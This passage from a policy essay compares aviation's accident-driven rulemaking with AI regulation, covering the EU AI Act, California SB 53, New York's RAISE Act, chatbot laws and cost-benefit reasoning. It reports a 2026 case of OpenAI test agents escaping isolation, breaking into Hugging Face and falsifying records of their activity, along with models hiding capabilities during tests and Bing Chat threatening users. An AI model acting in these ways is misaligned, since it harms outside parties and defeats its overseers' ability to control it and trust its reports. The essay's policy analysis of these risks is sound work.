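Jennifer Homendy, the NTSB's chair, went further and testified that the crash "wouldn't have occurred" if the ROTOR Act had been in force. This is plausible but not certain. Birkland noted that after a disaster, advocates often argue that their preferred policy would have prevented it. The ROTOR Act's advocates had unusually good evidence, but the FAA's failure to act on years of near misses was at least as important a cause. Daleo (2026), in *Congress Strikes Deal on ADS-B Legislation*, reported that 47 of the NTSB's 50 recommendations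 from the accident were still open on the day of the agreement.

### Can a near miss open a policy window?

Birkland's definition includes events that only reveal the possibility of harm, so in principle an event without deaths can qualify. The close calls of 2023 are the best recent test of this. In January, an American Airlines jet crossed a runway in New York while a Delta jet was taking off. In February, a FedEx aircraft landing in fog at Austin, Texas, came within about 200 feet of a Southwest jet taking off from the same runway. These events were sudden and easy to picture, and the public heard about them within days.

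In May 2024, after these and other close calls, Congress passed the aviation law that requires 25-hour cockpit voice recorders. It also required the FAA to hire more controllers and improve the equipment that tracks aircraft on the ground. Near misses can lead Congress to impose requirements that the FAA had rejected as too expensive, such as 25-hour recorders on existing airliners.

The near misses influenced the contents of a bill that Congress had to pass anyway, because the FAA's legal authority and funding expire every few years. It seems much less likely that they would have led to a separate law, as the Colgan crash did.

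The same law added five daily round trips at Reagan National Airport, over the objections of senators from Virginia and Maryland, who cited a recent near miss on one of its runways. There is no evidence that the new flights contributed to the 2025 collision. But even as Congress responded to close calls elsewhere, it added traffic to an airport where the FAA's unpublished data showed thousands of close encounters with helicopters. Most of those encounters never became news, though they could have alarmed the public.

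### What makes a proposal ready?

A proposal is easiest to adopt when the technology it requires already exists. After the San Diego collision in 1978, Congress had no finished device to require. By 2025, some airlines had ADS-B In on their newer aircraft, and private pilots commonly used portable receivers with a tablet.

Supporters also have to address objections from those who would have to comply. AVweb's *House Passes ALERT Act* (2026) reported that the House bill won the support of a large pilots' association partly by letting many private pilots keep their portable receivers and by restricting other uses of the position data. The final agreement kept an exception for special military missions. Such concessions can weaken a remedy. Labour groups opposed portable devices for airline use because the NTSB's simulations had shown that pilots would have to look away from their instruments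 at a critical moment. The agreement requires built-in equipment on larger aircraft to try to avoid this problem.

A proposal that is ready when a crash happens is not necessarily the right remedy. The 1,500-hour rule was as easy to write into a bill as an ADS-B In requirement, but the evidence for it was much weaker. Haste alone cannot explain the difference, because the Senate also passed the ROTOR Act before the NTSB had finished its investigation. The NTSB had spent years arguing for ADS-B In, and in 2026 it checked the House bill against its recommendations before the final House vote.

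Before a crash, regulators could more often test safety equipment, estimate its price and calculate how many accidents it would have to prevent, even for rules that would currently fail the benefit-cost test. The FAA found only after TWA Flight 800 exploded that an airliner's fuel tank could safely contain more oxygen than the usual military standard allowed. If it had found this when it first proposed inerting in 1974, it might have had a cheaper system to offer Congress in 1996.

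## Should AI be regulated before a catastrophe rather than after one?

Some AI rules should come before a catastrophe, especially rules that require developers to keep records, report failures and let outsiders test their systems. Aviation's history gives weaker support for early limits on what companies may build or release. The question matters most for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and for disasters that would kill thousands of people or be irreversible.

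*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for firm evidence may leave the public exposed to serious harm. Bullock (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, describes two common answers. One is "permissionless innovation", in which the government enforces existing laws and otherwise relies on voluntary standards. The other is the precautionary principle, under which developers must show that a system is safe before proceeding.

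### The argument from aviation

The case for acting early has four steps:

1. Aviation could learn from accidents because each crash was limited in scale, left evidence, had a cause that investigators could trace, and came before years of similar flying in which the remedy paid off.
2. For some AI risks, at least one of these conditions does not hold.
3. Where a condition fails, waiting for an accident costs too much or teaches too little.
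4. Regulators can write rules in advance that do more good than harm.

A technology may be too dangerous to learn about through accidents even though nobody knows how to regulate it well.

### How large would the first accident be?

An accidental airliner crash can kill only the people on board and those nearby. The accidents that led to the rules on cabin fires, cargo holds and fuel tanks killed between 23 and 230 people each. Some AI failures may have no such limit. Bengio and colleagues note that a small number of models support applications in health care, finance and education, so one fault could affect all of them at once. The faulty software on the 737 MAX brought down one aircraft at a time, and the FAA could ground the rest. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

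But most AI failures so far have been small enough to learn from. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect this to continue because organisations test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. If someone told a robot to fetch paper clips as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before giving it more power. Even serious incidents can be limited. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. By August, policymakers and researchers were discussing the lessons at an event that the Institute for Law & AI helped to host (LawAI, 2026).

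Testing a system on minor tasks reveals danger only if a dangerous system also misbehaves when little is at stake. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which could hide dangerous capabilities. A run of successes can also mislead. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine times before it exploded in 1986. If every flight had carried a 1 in 10 chance of disaster, the chance of nine successes in a row would still have been about 39 per cent.

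The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that some experts thought severe risks were decades away, while others expected them within a few years. The 2026 edition, based on evidence from before December 2025, judged that AI systems could not yet escape human control permanently. The concern about the scale of a possible accident therefore applies only to certain disasters and does not justify special treatment for every use of AI. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argues that more urgent harms should come first because researchers have limited resources. Regulators can already study many of those harms, so they can act on them without relying on the argument about scale.

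### Would it leave evidence?

Crash investigators have wreckage, radar data and recordings, and the NTSB publishes its findings. AI developers hold most of the equivalent records and often do not have to share them. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users. According to Casper and colleagues, the company fixed the problems but never published a report on the decisions that led to them. Even with full access, researchers often cannot explain how a model produced a particular output.

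An AI failure could leave better evidence than an air crash in one respect, because copies of the model survive, whereas a crash usually destroys the aircraft. If someone has kept the inputs and settings, investigators can run the model again and look for where it went wrong.

However, someone must require those records before the accident. Russia required flight recorders, and the error in the Cessna Caravan's minimum speeds for icy conditions came to light only after a crash there. Even a regulator that intends to learn from accidents therefore needs some rules in advance.

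People must also be willing to report what went wrong. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites Chatzipanagiotis's argument that the European Union could improve its AI incident reporting by separating it from legal liability and having an independent body investigate, as aviation does. *Beyond Training* adds that aviation accepts some failures but invests heavily in learning from each one, a commitment AI governance has not yet made.

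### Could anyone trace the cause?

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport with social media. When a vehicle crashes, investigators can often trace the harm to a product failure, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once, whereas researchers still disagree about which harms social media algorithms cause. Harms from AI will probably be easy to trace in some uses and disputed in others. Bengio and colleagues add that several parties may share responsibility for an AI failure, including the model's developer, the company that built an application on it, and the user.

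This is probably the weakest part of the argument from aviation, because regulators can act without knowing the exact cause. The NTSB never established what ignited the fuel vapour on TWA Flight 800, but inerting protects a tank from any spark. Harms that are hardest to trace also tend to be gradual, whereas a catastrophe would usually be obvious. A large cyberattack might be an exception, since the attackers could hide which AI model they used, or whether they used one at all.

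### Would the lesson still apply?

In *The Aviation Paradox*, Downer (2017) asks how airliners became so reliable when no test could have shown that they would be. The FAA expects each safety-critical system to average more than a billion hours between failures. Testing a single system for that long would take over 114,000 years, and engineers can never be certain that a test matches real flight closely enough.

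Downer answers that manufacturers have refined the same basic design for almost 70 years. The industry flies large numbers of nearly identical aircraft, investigates the failures and avoids changes that would make the lessons irrelevant. Airliners have oval windows, for example, because two crashes of the de Havilland Comet in the 1950s showed that rectangular ones caused cracks at the corners. Airliners adopted lighter materials and electronic flight controls decades after military aircraft did. *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, a later article by Downer, describes this learning as "a painful, expensive, decades-long grind".

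Concorde departed from the familiar design and lost much of the benefit. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights with one fatal crash, in 2000. Downer considers it about ten times less reliable than conventional airliners. One crash is a small sample, but at a true rate of one per million flights, the chance of any crash in 50,000 flights would have been only about 5 per cent.

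AI changes much faster than aircraft. Bengio and colleagues write that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major laws usually take years. Fire protection in cargo holds was still useful almost five years after the ValuJet crash because airliners stay in service for decades. If a developer replaced its model every year, a rule that took five years would first apply to the model's fifth successor.

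There are two replies. First, developers can change a model on their own computers much faster than airlines can refit thousands of aircraft, so the fairer comparison may be with an airworthiness directive, which the FAA can issue within days. Second, lessons may carry over from one model to the next. Most leading models share the same basic architecture, and Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that separately developed models process information in similar ways. Because of this similarity, many models can share a fault, but a remedy found for one can also help fix the others. Developers could test how long lessons last by checking whether the failures of old models recur in new ones.

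### Can regulators write the right rule in advance?

Aviation already has proactive rules. According to Lawfare, the FAA must approve a new aircraft before it goes into service. But if Downer is right, the FAA's approval is reliable mainly because the agency knows how similar aircraft have performed. A regulator approving a new kind of AI system would not have that record. Bengio and colleagues also warn that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how a model will behave in real use. Using the FAA's approval process for AI would therefore not produce the same results.

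Early rules can also entrench a bad design. Regulators kept their standard for cargo holds without smoke detectors long after manufacturers had begun building holds too large for it. Some AI rules may have a similar problem because they apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers can now also improve a model's performance by using more computing power when it answers questions, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold.

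Winter and Bullock object in *Radical Optionality* that the precautionary principle gives little guidance on what to regulate, because it starts from uncertainty about the risks. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) similarly asks whether a proposed rule acts where the risk arises.

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences outside the model. They favour better email filters and security training because a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster. Against biological attacks, they suggest screening orders for synthetic biology products and tracking dangerous materials. They call this approach resilience, meaning that society prepares to limit harm and recover from it.

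These defences would also have to be in place before a catastrophe, so the two sides disagree partly about where to act. Resilience resembles fuel-tank inerting, while restrictions on models are more like eliminating ignition sources, which depends on finding them all. The FAA eventually required both measures for fuel tanks.

### What early rules cost

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that some restrictions need an especially strong justification, including those that respond to harm nobody has yet demonstrated, burden people who would not cause it, or bypass the normal process of government. As a warning, they cite the US government's attempts to restrict encryption software in case criminals used it. Courts and later administrations removed those restrictions, and encryption became essential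 to online banking and shopping.

They also doubt that restricting access to powerful models would achieve much, because open-weight models with similar abilities would follow within months. But they accept that even a short delay can help defenders prepare. How much it helps depends on whether anyone uses the time to fix vulnerable systems, such as those in hospitals and power grids.

Restrictions may also move a risk elsewhere, as the FAA feared with child seats. Winter and Bullock raise a similar concern that strict rules could push AI developers into countries with less oversight. The net effect on safety depends on how many would move and how much more dangerous the alternative is.

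Casper and colleagues reduce the conflict by distinguishing two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning a use. Process regulation governs how developers work, for example by making them register large models, document their risk assessments and report incidents. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules, which would produce better evidence. They propose 15 such process rules.

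Companies might object that 15 requirements are too many. Casper and colleagues reply that leading developers have already promised to take even the most burdensome steps, such as risk assessments. Another objection is that the information could lead to stricter rules later, but the researchers answer that this would happen only if policymakers concluded from the information that such rules were necessary. Narayanan and Kapoor, who oppose many restrictions on models, also support transparency requirements, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

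### A break-even calculation for an AI safeguard

The method the FAA used for voice recorders can also be applied to AI. Suppose a law required independent experts to test every new frontier model for its ability to help with a major cyber or biological attack, and required the developer to fix any serious problem before release. Suppose also that this safeguard would cost $500 million a year and prevent a quarter of such attacks, each of which would kill 10,000 people and cause $58 billion in other damage. At the Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million for each death prevented, the total loss from each attack would be $200 billion.

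All these figures are invented except the value of a death prevented. The break-even probability is the yearly cost divided by the loss that the safeguard would prevent:

$0.5 billion ÷ ($200 billion × 0.25) = 0.01

The safeguard would therefore be worth its cost if the chance of such an attack without it were at least 1 in 100 a year. The table shows how the answer depends on the other assumptions.

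| Assumptions | Yearly cost | Loss from one attack | Share prevented | Break-even yearly probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $0.5 billion | $200 billion | 25% | 1 in 100 |
| Testers miss more dangers | $0.5 billion | $200 billion | 5% | 1 in 20 |
| Delays to useful models add $4.5 billion | $5 billion | $200 billion | 25% | 1 in 10 |
| Attack kills 1 million people | $0.5 billion | $15 trillion | 25% | 1 in 7,500 |

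The calculation can settle some disagreements. Someone who puts the yearly probability of the attack at 1 in 50 and someone who puts it at 1 in 5 should both support the original safeguard. It also shows that it would be useful to know what share of dangers the experts catch. If they caught 5 per cent instead of 25 per cent, the attack would have to be five times as likely to justify the cost. Researchers could test this by giving the experts models with known dangers and counting how many they found.

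The probability of an attack is a matter of judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a sound estimate needs either a record of similar events, as car insurers have, or a precise model, as poker players have. AI forecasters have neither, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. If estimates ranged from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000 a year, they would not show whether the probability was above or below the break-even point of 1 in 100. A few years without an attack would not help much, because even if the true probability were 1 in 100 a year, there would be a 90 per cent chance of no attack in ten years.

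A different problem is that assuming a large enough disaster can make almost any safeguard look worthwhile, as the last row of the table shows. Winter and Bullock come close to accepting this when they write that if AI may soon transform society, almost anything governments can do to improve the odds even slightly is worth its cost. But a policy intended to improve the odds might worsen them. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that restricting powerful models to a few companies would create single points of failure. When the possible loss is enormous, whether a policy raises or lowers the risk matters more than whether it costs $500 million or $5 billion.

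A process rule can fail a cost-benefit test even if it is cheap. If a reporting requirement cost $20 million a year and prevented 1 per cent of attacks, its break-even probability would also be 1 in 100. But this calculation leaves out the value of what regulators might learn from the reports. The NTSB criticised the same omission in the FAA's analysis of flight recorders.

That value can be large. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the attack is impossible and a 10 per cent chance that its yearly probability is 1 in 10. The average yearly probability is then 1 in 100, so the safeguard would only break even. If researchers could find out which was true, the government would adopt the safeguard only if it was needed, and the average net benefit would rise from zero to $450 million a year. A risk that may turn out to be zero can therefore still justify spending on evidence. Narayanan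 and Kapoor call such risks "speculative", and they include the possibility that an AI system causes a catastrophe by acting against its developer's or user's intentions.

### Rules that take effect when evidence arrives

A government can also write a rule before an accident but apply it only once the evidence reaches a set level. Bengio and colleagues describe "if-then" commitments, in which a developer promises stronger safeguards if a model shows a particular dangerous ability. Winter and Bullock want regulators to have flexible powers and definitions that they can update faster than Congress can change a law. This approach would spare developers of less dangerous models the cost of the strictest rules. It would also require a response to warning signs, a requirement the FAA lacked before the Washington collision.

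It is difficult to choose a measure that detects the danger. A model that recognises a test may hide the ability being tested, so the safeguard that the result is meant to trigger would never take effect. The FAA similarly missed the danger around Reagan National Airport when it reviewed flagged encounters there. Regulators could also use real-world incidents as a trigger, but some would then have to happen before the stronger safeguards applied.

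## Have AI rules so far come before harm or after it?

AI rules have come both before harm and after it. Europe, California and New York passed laws to prevent AI catastrophes before any had happened, but California regulated companion chatbots only after a teenager's death. The catastrophe laws mostly require developers to publish their plans and report serious harm. After OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026 without injuring anyone, a California official said the state's law did not require a report.

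### Laws written before a catastrophe

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce any risk of large-scale harm. The developer must also keep the model secure and report serious incidents, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure. If the European Commission has serious concerns, it can tell the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

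The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model might do this by helping someone make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight or escaping its developer's control. Large developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce such risks. About every three months, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

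New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same thresholds and definition of catastrophe, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The New York penalties in the table come from Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
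| Training threshold | 10²⁵ calculations | 10²⁶ calculations | 10²⁶ calculations |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | None | $500 million a year | $500 million a year |
| Main duties | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, keep the model secure | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish risk summaries for new models | Register with the state, publish a safety framework and model reports |
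| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| In force | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million in Europe, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

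SB 53 lets a developer choose its own thresholds and safeguards, and sets no level of danger at which the developer must stop. The state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, but the developer may weaken that framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, defends this approach, arguing that AI changes too fast for detailed rules and that compulsory transparency is the right place to start.

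These laws show that AI rules don't always come after harm, just as aviation rules don't. But the laws mostly impose the kind of rule that costs less to comply with. The California legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily.

How well developers comply is also uncertain. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said in September 2026 that OpenAI may have broken SB 53 by releasing new models without publishing the risk assessments it had promised, including those on loss of control (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

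### Delays and the federal challenge

Europe was the slowest of the three. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 but could not fine a developer of general-purpose models until August 2026, more than five years later. SB 53 took effect three months after Governor Gavin Newsom signed it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, but left the duties on general-purpose models in place.

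New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, first signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, days after President Trump issued an order against state regulation of AI (National Law Review). She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to a law firm's summary (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The final version doesn't require outside audits or protect whistleblowers, and its fines are lower than in the original (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). The state opened its registration website in November, and a week later the attorney general set up a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

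Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president cannot repeal a state law. Six months later, states were regulating AI more than before, according to the Associated Press's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Illinois has since joined California and New York by passing its own AI law, which takes effect in 2027.

Congress could override state AI laws. In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also stop states, for three years, from enforcing laws on the development of AI models (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). The bill's effect on safety would depend on whether the federal duties were stronger than the state laws they replaced.

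### Chatbot rules after teenagers' deaths

In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after months of conversations with a companion chatbot on Character.AI. His mother sued the company that October. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI over their son's suicide.

OpenAI made changes before California passed a law. In September 2025 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he was "encouraged" by what the company had done since the parents sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). In October Newsom signed *Senate Bill 243*, which covers companion chatbots. Operators must tell users that the chatbot is a machine if users might otherwise mistake it for a person. They must also have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide, and remind children at least every three hours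 to take a break.

This case fits the trigger claim. The law came about 20 months after the Florida death, close to the 21 months between the ValuJet crash and the cargo-hold rule. Legislators could hear from parents about a specific product and a specific child, which isn't possible with a hypothetical catastrophe.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, seeking up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). The Florida Attorney General's complaint alleges that children have become addicted to a product that "feigns human compassion". In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed 13 bills to protect children from technology (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

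### The bill that California rejected

More demanding safeguards against catastrophe have been harder to enact. In 2024 California's legislature approved SB 1047, but the bill did not become law. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, it would have made frontier developers assess whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple infrastructure. It would also have required annual outside audits and a way to shut the models down.

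Eight members of Congress told Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical", and OpenAI's leaders opposed it. Newsom vetoed it that September. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that it set strict standards based on model size without enough regard to whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, left the compulsory audits and the shutdown requirement out of SB 53.

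This resembles the FAA's record, in which rules requiring expensive changes to existing aircraft were the most likely to come only after a crash. But it is only moderate evidence of neglect. SB 1047 identified the danger of losing control of a model and proposed remedies, but in 2024 legislators had no serious incident to show that the danger was near or that the remedies would work.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

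In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models running as agents, which could take many steps without supervision. The agents were supposed to stay isolated from the internet. But about 700 agents took part in an attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face that lasted roughly two and a half days, according to a legal complaint summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents gained access to five customer datasets. Hugging Face found no effect on its other customer-facing models and data.

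In aviation terms, the break-in was a near miss, because it did little damage but revealed a weakness that could lead to much more. But at a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said it "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

The reason is the law's definition of a reportable incident. Theft of a model or loss of control over one counts only if someone dies or is injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass also counts. An incident without harm is reportable only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

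That last provision might have applied because, according to Mission Local, the agents falsified some records of their own activity. The law exempts deception only during a test meant to provoke it, and OpenAI was testing hacking skills. The state could still have concluded that the agents' behaviour did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York's definition is very similar, so its shorter deadline would probably not have helped.

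Federal aviation rules are broader, requiring airlines to notify the NTSB immediately of certain dangerous events, such as an in-flight fire or a flight control failure, even if nobody is hurt. Europe's voluntary code of practice for AI developers also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, with a deadline of five days. But the EU Act regulates models on the European market, so it is less clear how far it applies to a model that a company is only testing.

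### An investigation on the company's terms

OpenAI allowed three outside researchers to investigate. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices and published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They stated that OpenAI had not removed anything important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

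According to Mission Local, the researchers could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to investigate whether its safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. The NTSB's report on the Washington collision listed the FAA's own decisions first among the causes, but the researchers could not have reached a similar conclusion about OpenAI under these terms.

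A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the report's copy on the forum LessWrong, wanted investigators to have "NTSB-level access", by law if necessary. METR has asked all AI companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

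### Did the break-in change the rules?

OpenAI first changed its own practices, saying it was isolating its tests more thoroughly, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. It had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Airlines similarly changed their position on smoke detectors after the ValuJet crash.

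The table lists the main public responses and whether each one binds AI developers.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Binding on developers? |
|---|---|---|
| 9 September | California passes two laws on AI auditors | They regulate auditors and do not make developers hire one |
| 18 September | Newsom orders state agencies to plan new safety measures | No |
| 9 November | Six countries and ten companies sign the Paris Call | No |
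| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | Only if a court orders changes |
| 18 November | California publishes recommendations for stricter laws | No |
| 23 November | The UN Secretary-General calls for a global framework | No |

The two September laws are the closest thing to a new binding rule. One sets criteria for organisations that verify the safety of AI systems, and the other requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by 2029. But legislators had introduced both bills in early 2025, more than a year before the break-in. As with many aviation laws, the event may have helped existing proposals to pass.

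California's lawsuit relies on its general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. Bonta alleges that OpenAI endangered the public and misled it about safety. According to the complaint, the company told his investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his inquiry by withholding details of the other incidents (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replied that the case targets a problem facing "every major AI lab" (The Straits Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the allegations yet.

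The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would total only $400,000, but the court could count violations differently. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. Court-ordered changes to how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties.

International responses have been weaker. Signers of the Paris Call promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the call has no deadlines, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent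 oversight, Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

The break-in did work as a focusing event in that it drew attention. It was sudden, it revealed the possibility of worse harm, and most officials learned of it when the public did. One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot" and feared it might be the last. Later disclosures of similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta added to the alarm, so the break-in was not the only cause of what followed.

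By early December 2026, however, California had no new rule requiring developers to report the next such incident. Five months is a short time to judge by, since the near misses between airliners in early 2023 took more than a year to influence a law.

Supporters of SB 1047 think the veto set back AI policy in California. Wiener told Mission Local that his original bill would have covered the break-in, and a former OpenAI employee estimated that it would have advanced state policy by about two years. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had opposed the bill, said they had no regrets, and Khanna still prefers federal regulation. It is uncertain whether the bill would have prevented the attack. An annual audit might have missed the flaw, and a shutdown switch helps only after somebody notices a problem. But Newsom's objection to the bill looks weaker now, because it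 focused on where companies deploy their models, and these models caused trouble during testing.

The evidence of neglect is stronger against OpenAI than against the state. Critics allege that the company noticed irregular activity in May and kept testing without adequate safeguards. If they are right, it had a specific warning about its own systems two months before the attack.

### Which of aviation's mechanisms does AI have?

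| Mechanism | In force for AI | Only proposed or voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Required in Europe and California, and in New York from January 2027 | Wider reporting, which California's November report recommends |
| Independent investigation | No permanent body like the NTSB | Investigations that companies choose to allow |
| Shared data on precursors | None comparable to the FAA's ASIAS system | Alerts under the Paris Call, sharing between states |
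| Thresholds that oblige action | Developers' own thresholds, which California can enforce | Emergency shutdown orders, limits on self-improving AI |

AI is furthest behind aviation on shared data. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the governor and legislature an annual summary of reported incidents, without company names. Since the law leaves out most near misses, the summary may contain very little. OpenAI publicly disclosed only about a third of the incidents that California says the company acknowledged. California and New York exempt individual reports from their public-records laws, which may protect trade secrets and security but stops outside researchers from looking for patterns.

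The states could at least share the reports with each other. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes doing this through a secure platform that financial regulators already have. Developers would also need access to some of the findings, as airlines have through ASIAS.

The recommendations in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) would bring AI rules closer to aviation rules on the other mechanisms. The state would set minimum standards and require independent testing while companies train and use their models. It could order a company to shut down a model in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors without human input. Most of this would need new legislation.

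A shutdown power would resemble the FAA's power to ground an aircraft, which the agency used on the 737 MAX only after a second crash. To oblige the state to act, a law would have to specify in advance what evidence requires action. For example, it could require a developer to stop a type of test whenever an AI agent reached an outside system without permission, and to get an independent expert's approval before resuming it.
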